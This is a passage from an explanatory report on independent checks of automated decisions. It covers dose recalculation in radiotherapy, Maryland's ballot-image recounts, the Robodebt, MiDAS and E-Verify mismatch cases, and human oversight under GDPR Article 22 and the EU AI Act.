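The limits have to allow for harmless differences between good programs. Sun, Rangaraj and colleagues recalculated 16 plans in a second planning system and found average differences within 3 per cent for head-and-neck plans and 2 per cent for the others (*Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation*, 2012). Differences can be far larger for very small organs. In *Cross verification of independent dose recalculation* (Han, Yi and colleagues, 2020), the maximum doses to the lens of the eye calculated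 by two programs differed by 11 per cent on average. The lens is so small that a slight shift in position can change its dose considerably. A 3 per cent limit for every organ would therefore raise many false alarms.

A 2012 survey of AAPM members, described in the Task Group 219 report, found that the most common limit for plans of this type was 5 per cent. More than half of the users compared the dose at only one point, which can easily miss an error elsewhere in the body.

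A clinic can also derive a limit from its own records. Chatchumnan and colleagues did this for proton therapy, which had no specific limits. Across 50 plans, an average of 95.9 per cent of points passed, and they set one limit at 90.7 per cent, about two standard deviations lower. A plan below that limit is unusual for the clinic, but the limit doesn't show whether the difference would harm a patient.

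Xu and colleagues propose that a physicist measure every plan the recalculation flags. The physicist runs the planned treatment on a phantom, a plastic object fitted with radiation detectors, and compares the readings with the planned dose. If they agree, treatment can begin. In one case they disagreed because the plan required the metal leaves to move very quickly. Halving the leaves' maximum speed produced a plan that passed both the recalculation and the measurement. The physicist could resolve the disagreement with a new measurement, whereas the London breast-screening arbitrators had to re-examine existing images.

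### Thirty planted errors

To find out how many errors recalculation catches, Wegener and colleagues took 30 head-and-neck plans from their hospital's records and made 30 faulty versions. Seven had wrong tissue densities, four left out part of the patient's body, eight used the wrong type of beam, and 11 had a distorted beam model. Each fault changed at least one of 15 important dose figures by 2 per cent or more.

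The researchers then tried two ways of comparing the recalculated dose with the planned one, and measured the plans on a phantom. In the table, sensitivity is the share of faulty plans that a check flagged, which corresponds to coverage, and specificity is the share of sound plans that it let through.

| Check | Faulty plans flagged | Sound plans flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
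| Recalculation, comparing tumour doses | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 87% | 70% |
| Recalculation, gamma analysis | 14 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 47% | 97% |
| Measurement on a phantom | 23 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 77% | 70% |

The first two rows use the same second program, so the large gap between them comes entirely from the comparator. Comparing tumour doses, with a threshold of 1.5 per cent, caught nearly twice as many errors as gamma analysis. A plan could pass gamma analysis if about 90 per cent of the points agreed, even if many of the points that disagreed were in the tumour.

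The AAPM's limit for gamma analysis might miss even more. Wegener and colleagues used the same tolerances of 3 per cent and 2 millimetres and found that a pass rate of 93.2 per cent was the best threshold for their plans. A lower limit of 88 to 90 per cent would let through at least as many faulty plans.

Recalculation and measurement had different weaknesses. Measurement often missed wrong densities, because the phantom replaces the patient's body and the densities in the patient's scan no longer matter. The four errors that the tumour-dose comparison missed were all in the beam model and affected narrow beams or the edges of beams, and measurement missed some errors of this kind too. Using both checks would probably catch more errors than either alone, but could still miss these subtle ones.

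The 87 per cent figure may be somewhat too high. Eleven of the planted errors involved settings that the second program ignores, so its result was likely to differ. A sound plan that used the same settings correctly might also have been flagged. The researchers also chose each threshold to suit these 60 plans. On seven new errors, the tumour-dose comparison caught six, measurement four and gamma analysis two. The three methods ranked in the same order as before, but seven errors is a very small sample.

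Half the plans in the experiment were faulty, a much higher share than we would expect in a real hospital. If one plan in 100 were faulty, a check with 87 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity would raise about 35 alarms for every faulty plan it caught.

### An outside recalculation against clinics' own checks

A larger comparison used errors that nobody had planted. The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), a US quality centre, has clinics plan and deliver a treatment to a phantom of the head and neck, and determines whether the phantom received the right dose. Clinics also submit the results of their own measurement checks. Kry and colleagues (2019), in *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, examined 339 of these phantom results. They recalculated each plan with IROC's own reference beam models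 and compared how well the recalculation and the clinic's check predicted the phantom result.

The recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to unacceptable results as the clinics' own checks. Kry's earlier conference presentation covered 337 results, of which 18 were failures. The recalculation flagged 13 of those failures (72 per cent), and the clinics' checks flagged one (6 per cent). With so few failures, the true sensitivity of the recalculation could be anywhere from just under half to about 90 per cent, but the clinics' checks plainly did badly.

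The recalculation also raised more false alarms, but it was better overall. It rated a randomly chosen failure as worse than a randomly chosen success 79 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the clinics' measurements. Neither method was good at detecting modest errors.

This is some of the best evidence that an outside recalculation can find errors a deployer's own check has missed. It doesn't show how much of the advantage came from IROC being outside the clinic, because IROC also used a different method. A clinic that recalculated its own plans might do nearly as well. But IROC's beam models did not depend on the clinic's, so a mistake in a clinic's beam model could not affect both calculations.

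### Alarms in everyday use

Xu and colleagues looked for a threshold that would let a hospital measure fewer plans without missing any failures. Of 207 past plans, 14 had failed measurement. A threshold strict enough to catch all 14 also flagged 54 of the 193 that had passed, a specificity of 72 per cent.

The team then tried the threshold for a month on 110 new plans. The recalculation flagged 33, of which one failed measurement. The team measured all 110 plans and found that the recalculation had missed no failures, though one failure is too few to estimate its sensitivity reliably. The hospital could have skipped measuring the other 77 plans, saving about 385 minutes of machine time.

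This trial treated phantom measurements as correct, but in Wegener and colleagues' experiment the same type of phantom missed seven of 30 planted errors. Some of the 77 plans that passed both checks could therefore still have been faulty. Even when people can measure the right answer, a convenient measurement isn't always accurate enough to judge other checks by.

A check can also run for years without catching anything. Sun and colleagues performed about 4,000 measurement checks in three years and found no error that required a change of treatment. They had to repeat about 15 per cent of the measurements because of equipment failures or mistakes in preparing the check. Staff found some data-entry errors during the period through routine reviews of patients' charts instead. The plans may have been very good, but Kry and colleagues' results suggest that the measurements may also have missed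 errors.

Recalculating the dose can expose a fault in the planning software, but Sun and colleagues rate it as unable to detect a machine that fires from the wrong angle or has a badly positioned leaf. They suggest also analyzing the machine's log files. None of the pre-treatment checks they rated can detect a wrong prescription or a change in the patient's body since the scan.

### Recounting Maryland's ballots

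In Maryland, scanners record an image of each paper ballot and the voting system counts the votes. For the 2020 and 2022 elections, the state hired the company Clear Ballot to recount the votes from those images with its own software. The Maryland State Board of Elections' *2022 Gubernatorial Primary and General Election* describes the procedure.

Before the election, the board gives Clear Ballot the ballot designs for all 24 counties and reports showing that no votes have yet been cast. Afterwards, the counties send the ballot images from early voting and election day. Clear Ballot counts them, resolves any ballots its software can't read and sends its totals to the board. The board withholds the official results until it has these totals, so that the company can't adjust its count to match. Once officials have counted the remaining postal and provisional ballots (those cast by voters whose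 eligibility is still in question), Clear Ballot repeats the comparison for the whole election.

The comparison starts with the number of ballots, by county and by precinct (the local voting district), to check that both systems counted the same set. It then moves to the votes for each candidate. If the two counts differ by 0.5 per cent or more in any contest, the board reviews the difference, and the review may include examining the paper ballots by hand.

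Some differences have harmless explanations. According to the board's account of the 2020 elections, the two systems treat certain write-in votes differently when a voter has chosen more than one candidate. In some contests, this alone could push the difference above the threshold. The board produces reports with and without write-ins and applies the threshold to the version without them. This avoids false alarms, but an error confined to write-in votes would not trigger a review.

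In the 2020 primary, a printing error in Baltimore also caused a problem that neither system could handle. It left some ballots out of line with the scanners. The voting system couldn't read two contests on these ballots, and Clear Ballot's software couldn't read some of them either. People had to copy the affected votes onto new ballots before the voting system could count them. The failure was at least visible, which it might not have been if both systems had read the misplaced marks as votes for the same wrong candidate.

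The board publishes its comparison reports for each county, so anyone can look up the discrepancies. The reports don't measure what share of counting errors the recount would catch. To find that out, the board would have to run a test with known miscounts, as Wegener and colleagues did with treatment plans.

The 0.5 per cent threshold can also miss discrepancies that matter in close contests. If 100,000 people vote and the winner leads by 200, a difference of 400 votes between the two counts could decide the contest but would not reach the threshold. However, Maryland law lets officials order an investigation if an audit finds discrepancies that would alter an outcome, according to Verified Voting, a US election security organisation.

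Comparing totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If a system wrongly moves ten votes from Smith to Jones and ten from Jones to Smith, its totals will still be right. This hardly matters in an election, where only the totals decide who wins, but the same kind of error would matter a great deal in a benefit office. If the office paid one claimant €40 too little and another €40 too much, its total spending would be right, but the first claimant would still be underpaid.

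As of December 2024, Maryland's regulations still required a software audit of all ballot images after every statewide election (Code of Maryland Regulations, *Post-Election Audit*). An outside firm was doing this work in May 2024, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Maryland's Rigorous Audits Catch Election Night Error* (2024). In its accounts of the 2020 and 2022 audits, the state elections board described Clear Ballot's product as the only one ready for the job. A competitor, AuditEngine, ran a pilot in Rockville, Maryland, in 2023.

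### Faulty images and the paper behind them

Clear Ballot states in its *Maryland Public Ballot Portal* that its system shares no hardware or software with the voting system. Both systems use the same ballot images, however, so if a scanner loses a faint mark, skips a ballot or saves an altered image, the second program will work from the same faulty set of images. Comparing ballot numbers could reveal a missing image, but not a missing mark. Better counting software can't solve this, just as a better verifier couldn't catch the clerk's typing error.

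Some voters use a machine that marks the ballot for them and may print their choices both as text and as a barcode. Voters can check the text but not the barcode. If the barcode were wrong and both systems relied on it, they would agree on the same wrong votes. AuditEngine says its software reads the printed text instead, and that rival image audits don't. The company benefits from that comparison, but reading the text is the safer design.

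Checking a sample of the paper ballots by hand answers these objections, and Maryland's local boards do this after each statewide general election. According to the State Board's *2024 General Election* page, they must check at least 2 per cent of election-day precincts, including at least one randomly selected polling place in each county. They must also check a number of votes equal to at least 1 per cent of the early, postal and provisional ballots cast in the previous comparable election.

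The protection this gives depends on how widespread the fault is. A sample of one random polling place from each of 24 counties would have about a 92 per cent chance of including a fault that affected one polling place in ten, if the fault were spread evenly. The sample would probably miss a fault at a single polling place, because it includes only about one in 50. The recount of images, by contrast, covers every ballot but can't detect errors in the images themselves.

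Another weakness of the hand check is its timing, since local boards have up to 120 days after a general election to complete it. Under the 2019 version of the law, reproduced in Justia's *2019 Maryland Code*, an audit could not affect certified results and served to improve future elections. The image recount starts much sooner, before officials finalise the results, so it has a better chance of correcting errors in the current election.

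The State Board now also describes a risk-limiting audit, in which people check a larger sample of ballots by hand when the winning margin is smaller. This deals with the faulty images, because people read the paper itself, and with the fixed threshold, because they check more ballots when a small error could change the winner.

### What hiring, credit and welfare decisions lack

Disagreements about doses and votes are comparatively easy to handle because people can establish the right answer, have agreed in advance how large a difference matters, and know who should investigate.

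Hiring and credit decisions mostly lack the first of these. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. If the primary system refuses an applicant whom the verifier would have accepted, the bank can't find out which was right. An employer has the same problem with rejected applicants, and two sensible managers may also disagree about what makes a good employee. A verifier can reveal a disagreement about an applicant, but there may be no equivalent of the phantom or the paper ballot to show which system is wrong.

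Benefit awards are more like radiotherapy when documents can establish the correct amount, as in the baker's case, and more like hiring when they depend on judgement.

It is also harder to agree on a tolerance for a score than for a dose. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600, and two systems differ by 20 points. An applicant with scores of 780 and 800 gets the loan either way, but one with 590 and 610 qualifies under only one system. A fixed tolerance for the score would treat the two applicants alike. The bank would do better to compare the decisions as well, and to check applicants near the cut-off more closely, much as a risk-limiting audit checks more ballots when the margin is narrow.

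Naming a person to call is easier, since any organisation can do it. But the hospital physicist also has a phantom, time on the machine and the authority to change the plan, while the Polish job-centre advisers had little more than formal authority. A caseworker would need at least the right to request a bank statement and to suspend the decision until it arrives.

Even in hiring, an outside verifier can check the facts behind a judgement. For example, it can check whether the primary system read "2016 to 2024" on a nursing application as eight years' experience or as none, though it can't measure whether the applicant would have been a good nurse.

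## What happens to people when a mismatch is held against them?

In radiotherapy, a mismatch between two calculations delays treatment until a physicist finds the cause. Benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan demanded money from people because two sets of records did not match, and left them to show that the records were misleading. E-Verify, a US federal system, checks whether new employees may legally work and gives them a short time to contest a mismatch before they can lose the job. None of these systems repeats a whole decision, so none is fully independent verification, although E-Verify comes close.

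### Robodebt's averaging

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight because the law based each fortnight's benefit on their actual earnings in that fortnight. The tax office's records showed the yearly income that employers had reported.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment of the benefit they would not have received if they had earned the average.

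Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. They then lose the job, live on benefit from January to June and correctly report no earnings. The system spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so it finds A$1,000 of apparently undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. If every dollar of income reduced the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified rate), the false debt would be A$6,500. The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the total to A$7,150.

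Both records in this example are correct, and the error comes entirely from how the system compares them. The system could spread income over whatever period the employer gave, so averaging would have worked if the employer had reported that the job ended in December. But employers didn't have to give a period more precise than the whole tax year.

The yearly figure was still useful for some people. If someone is on benefit all year, their 26 fortnightly reports should add up to the yearly total, and a gap is a good reason to investigate. If someone worked half the year, an investigator can learn almost nothing about the other half from the total. The researcher who examined averaging for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, similarly argued in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings, which are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly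 students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

Robodebt therefore had a second source of data but no verifier. The tax office never calculated anyone's benefit, and the department that wanted the money back ran the comparison itself. A second system working from payslips would have found no debt in the example.

### From investigating to demanding an explanation

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the Royal Commission's account of the older method. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. Before raising any debt, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay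 records.

Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, using as little staff time as possible. This was about 14 times as many per year as before. Recipients now had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to addresses that people had left long ago. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

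Responding online could be as harmful as not responding. On the website, recipients saw the yearly income their employer had reported and a request to confirm it. Many did, since it was correct. The system then averaged that figure and raised a debt without warning them beforehand.

A pilot in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that if this continued, 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The real share was higher. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of people who had gone through the online system (99,404 people) had debts calculated by averaging.

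People still on benefit had 28 days after a debt notice to agree a repayment plan before the department automatically began withholding part of their payments. The department could take tax refunds, wages or savings from former recipients by sending a legal notice to whoever held the money. Software generated most of these legal notices too.

### Warnings that didn't stop the scheme

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the 2015 proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

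By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. A staff member told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence recipients or employers had already supplied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, then examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people.

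The tribunal that heard benefit appeals had also rejected averaging as proof of a debt in many decisions, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records. Each decision was in effect an independent recalculation by someone with authority, but it protected only the person who had appealed. The scheme continued until November 2019, shortly after the government's most senior legal adviser found aspects of the averaging unlawful.

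The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and report them to senior officials. It also proposed publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. Publication would probably have revealed the averaging sooner, but the public knew about it for almost three years before the scheme ended. Unless each disagreement suspended a debt, an outside verifier could have reported thousands of them in that time without changing anything.

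The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts. A first settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a second settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

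People who registered can choose a fixed payment or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The fixed payment is A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on whether the government took money from them that it had to give back. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

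### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a harsher consequence. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched people's records for discrepancies, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*. Until August 2015, the system could also determine that someone had committed fraud and impose a penalty. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) cites a state report that described the system as designed to work without human intervention.

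The agency sometimes treated a discrepancy as fraud because it had averaged a worker's wages over a quarter of a year. Suppose a worker earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims unemployment benefit for the other nine. Averaging gives $400 for every week, so the worker appears to have worked during all nine weeks of the claim and hidden the wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages.

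A finding of fraud also requires intent, which a comparison of wage records can't establish. Even if the worker was overpaid, the cause might have been a misunderstanding or the agency's mistake.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed, and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 per cent. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which the computer had passed the case to an investigator (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The more widely quoted figure of 93 per cent, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

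These percentages measure wrong findings of fraud, not wrong findings of overpayment. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, it had misread the quarterly wages. A reversal doesn't always prove innocence, because the agency also reversed findings it could no longer support with evidence.

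The lower figure for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. But an error rate of 44 per cent is still very high. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72 per cent of the reversals in this group were made because the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The investigators had evidently worked from the same misleading figure as the computer.

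The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how this affected two claimants. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had concealed information and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but the office that arranges hearings sent the protest back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. It then examined the information he had submitted, found that he had been eligible all along, and declared its decision void at the end of September.

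The other claimant, Teddy Broe, didn't see the agency's messages because they went to an online benefits account he no longer used. He appealed in April 2015, after learning of the decision, and the agency took his tax refunds in May. It first rejected the appeal as too late, then decided in his favour in November. Both men got their money back.

The court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for such treatment. About 3,000 people will share a $20 million settlement (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). Far more people had received wrong findings, but the class could include only those from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

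Like Robodebt, MiDAS fits the definition of independent verification poorly. The agency used its own system to check claims it had already paid, and nothing outside the agency recalculated the result.

### E-Verify

E-Verify is closer to an outside verifier. A US employer must examine a new employee's documents to confirm that the person may work in the country. An employer that uses E-Verify then enters details from the employment form, and the system compares them with Social Security Administration and Department of Homeland Security records. The government is therefore checking the same thing the employer has just checked. But a person, rather than a primary system, makes the first check, and E-Verify covers only the right to work, not the decision to hire.

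If the details don't match, the employer must tell the worker privately, and the worker has ten federal working days from the mismatch to decide whether to contest it. A worker who contests it gets eight federal working days to visit a Social Security office or contact Homeland Security, depending on which records caused the problem. During this time the employer may not dismiss or suspend the worker, or cut their pay, because of the mismatch. A worker who doesn't contest it can lose the job immediately.

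In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that E-Verify had confirmed about 97.4 per cent of workers immediately in the previous financial year. Another 0.3 per cent were confirmed after a mismatch, and 2.3 per cent were never confirmed. So about 12 of every 100 mismatches ended in confirmation. The government couldn't tell how many of the other 88 involved people without the right to work, and how many involved authorised workers who chose not to contest the result or whose employers never told them they could. Better records may have reduced false mismatches since then, but the same uncertainty affects any system that closes a case when the worker does nothing.

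A 2009 evaluation for the government by the research company Westat found that false mismatches affected authorised workers born abroad roughly 20 times as often as those born in the United States. One reason is that the records may not show that an immigrant has become a citizen. Agencies may also record names with several parts differently, which can cause mismatches.

The same evaluation estimated that E-Verify wrongly confirmed about half of the unauthorised workers it checked, mainly because they used the details of somebody with the right to work. The employer and the system make the same error in these cases, because the document looks convincing and matches a record, and neither check reveals that it belongs to someone else.

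### Who has to prove what, and who waits

The three systems differ most in what happens between the mismatch and the final decision.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | E-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to find the evidence | The recipient, for earnings up to five years old | The claimant, after a finding of fraud | The worker, with help from the agency holding the record |
| What happened during the dispute | Recovery could begin 28 days after the debt notice | The agency could take money despite a protest made in time | The worker keeps the job while contesting the mismatch |
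| Who bore the cost of delay | The recipient | The claimant | Mostly the employer, who may be training someone who has to leave |
| Whether a person with authority looked first | Usually not | Not in the 40,195 computer-only cases | Agency staff, but only if the worker contests |

The burden of proof should fall on whoever can get the evidence most easily. In Australia that was the department, which had legal powers to obtain pay records from employers, while a former employee could only ask. During its review, Michigan's state agency reversed findings based on quarterly wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it reported that employers were often reluctant to do so. A laid-off worker would be unlikely to have more success than the agency in getting these records.

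Suspending the debt during a dispute costs little by comparison. The Australian government collected an average of about A$1,970 from each person. At 5 per cent annual interest, waiting three months for that sum would cost the government about A$25, while the person might have to miss a rent payment to pay it immediately. Some genuine debtors would use the delay to avoid paying, but the government could still recover the money later from anyone who remained on benefit. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency neither start nor continue recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows it.

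However, suspending a decision helps only people who know about the mismatch. E-Verify protects a worker's job while the worker contests a mismatch, but an employer can prevent the contest by never telling the worker about it. A safer rule would keep the decision suspended until the agency had evidence that the person had received the notice.

### What silence proves

All three systems treated a failure to respond as a reason to decide against the person. This makes sense only if people who owe money are much more likely to stay silent than people who don't.

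Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people whose records don't match, and 300 of them owe money. If 80 per cent of those 300 ignore the letter, 240 don't reply. If 60 per cent of the other 700 also fail to reply, because the letter went to an old address or they couldn't find their payslips, that adds another 420. Only 36 per cent of the people who didn't reply owe anything, barely more than the 30 per cent of the whole group. If the agency raised a debt against everyone who didn't reply, 420 of the 660 debts would be false.

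In Michigan, the low rate of appeals was no evidence that the system was accurate. About 5,000 fraud findings from this period, or about 7 per cent, went through the appeals process. Nobody appealed the other 62,784, yet the agency eventually reversed 70 per cent of them.

### The administrative case for automatic decisions

The officials who designed these schemes faced real problems, most obviously the volume of cases. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, Australia's department would have needed 43 years to review 866,857 discrepancies. Many of the overpayments were also real. Most of Michigan's reversals concerned people who had received too much, and when staff recalculated Australian debts from proper records, some people still owed at least as much as the government had collected from them. Ignoring overpayments is unfair to claimants who report their earnings correctly.

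But the number of discrepancies overstated how much money there was to recover. A discrepancy didn't always mean an overpayment, because averaging could produce a discrepancy even when both records were correct. The Royal Commission also noted that staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. More files remained, but they were worth less.

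The savings were also smaller than expected. The government had predicted that reviews for the first three tax years would save A$1.1 billion before costs. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million to run and wind up, with a net loss of about A$565 million after savings. The second settlement could raise that loss to about A$1.1 billion. The A$971 million is more than A$2,200 for each of the 433,000 people with an unlawful debt, which would have paid for many hours of a caseworker's time. Some of that money would have been needed under any method, and some paid for reviews that ended without an unlawful debt, but the claim that individual review was too expensive looks weak.

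Averaging was an unusually bad method, so its failure doesn't show that all automatic decisions cost more than they save, especially when the sum is small. The argument against automation is stronger for decisions that accuse people, take their money or put them out of work, because errors there do the most harm and the people affected are often the least able to contest them.

Much of the work can still be automatic. E-Verify confirms the great majority of workers within seconds, without human attention. Software can also compare tax and benefit records, close the cases that match and ask employers for missing dates. Caseworkers can then examine the remaining mismatches before anyone receives a demand. For the person who worked from July to December, asking the employer when the job ended would have resolved the mismatch.

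## What does the law require, and who answers for the final decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions made by software alone, and using a second system in place of a person doesn't lift the restriction. A verifier can still help an organisation comply, because the law also calls for keeping errors in automated decisions low.

### Article 22 and the second machine

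Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that "automated" means without human intervention. When the primary system and the verifier agreed on the baker's March award, the office paid without anyone looking at the file. The decision was still solely automated, even though two systems and a comparator had handled the claim.

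The GDPR allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that protects the person's rights, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank might rely on its contract with a borrower. A benefit office would normally need a law, because it has no contract with the baker and consent means little from someone who needs the money for rent.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explained these rules in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how scoring worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

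The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies whether or not anyone complains.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. In the example of 10,000 decisions with an error correlation of 0.3, the verifier is right in about a quarter of the disagreements, so careful caseworkers would side with it about that often, which is far from "almost all". But if the office had a rule of always adopting the verifier's answer, that answer could itself be a decision under Article 22. The outside body might then need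 its own legal basis and have to explain its calculation to the baker. This would depend on whether it was a "controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that determines why and how to use personal data. A verifier that chooses its own methods and data sources is more likely to be a controller than a contractor that follows the office's instructions.

The court looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score, not at whether the score was accurate. A decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 if a caseworker reviews it but accepts the primary system's answer in almost every case, even if the system is reliable.

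According to the CJEU, a law that authorises automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. It must also require the organisation to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies. A verifier could help the organisation do this, but it can't replace the human intervention that people are entitled to.

### When only disputed cases reach a person

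In the same example, the office escalates about 1,008 cases and settles the other 8,992 without a person. Article 22 protects each individual, so a caseworker's review of another claimant's file does not help the baker, even though the office could truthfully say that its process involves caseworkers. Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) identifies this as one of five complications in applying Article 22 to decisions made in several stages. Some people's cases may be fully automated even if human involvement is generally adequate.

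Reviewing disputes finds far more errors per hour than reviewing agreed cases, which is a reason for a legislature to authorise the arrangement. But the agreed decisions are still automated, and they include all 246 shared errors. Those claimants receive a wrong decision that nobody has read, and only a request for human review is likely to correct it.

Such a request depends on the claimant knowing that something may be wrong. Robodebt and E-Verify showed that many people never respond to a mismatch even when an agency tells them about it. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions of this kind and to give meaningful information about the logic. For the baker, the useful sentence would be "We treated €1,000 as one month's pay." Telling the baker only that two independent systems had agreed might discourage a justified challenge.

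The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states left the change out. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the final text still depends on negotiations with the European Parliament.

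### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about what people must be able to do. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
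- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops safely

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish job-centre advisers whose managers prohibited overrides would have lacked that authority. A verifier could help an overseer notice errors, but the Act requires overseers to be people.

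Article 14 has a special rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so a second face-recognition program can't replace either of them. EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

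Two people can also make the same mistake about a blurred photograph. Suppose each confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, they will both confirm 10 of every 1,000 false matches, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will both confirm 37.

A simple benefit formula probably falls outside the Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A language model that reads payslips could fall within it, whether it is part of the primary system or the verifier. The Act exempts some systems that check a completed human assessment, but that exemption probably does not apply to a verifier that checks another machine's work.

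The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June the Council gave final approval to an amendment delaying them, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

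### Taking part in a decision or correcting it

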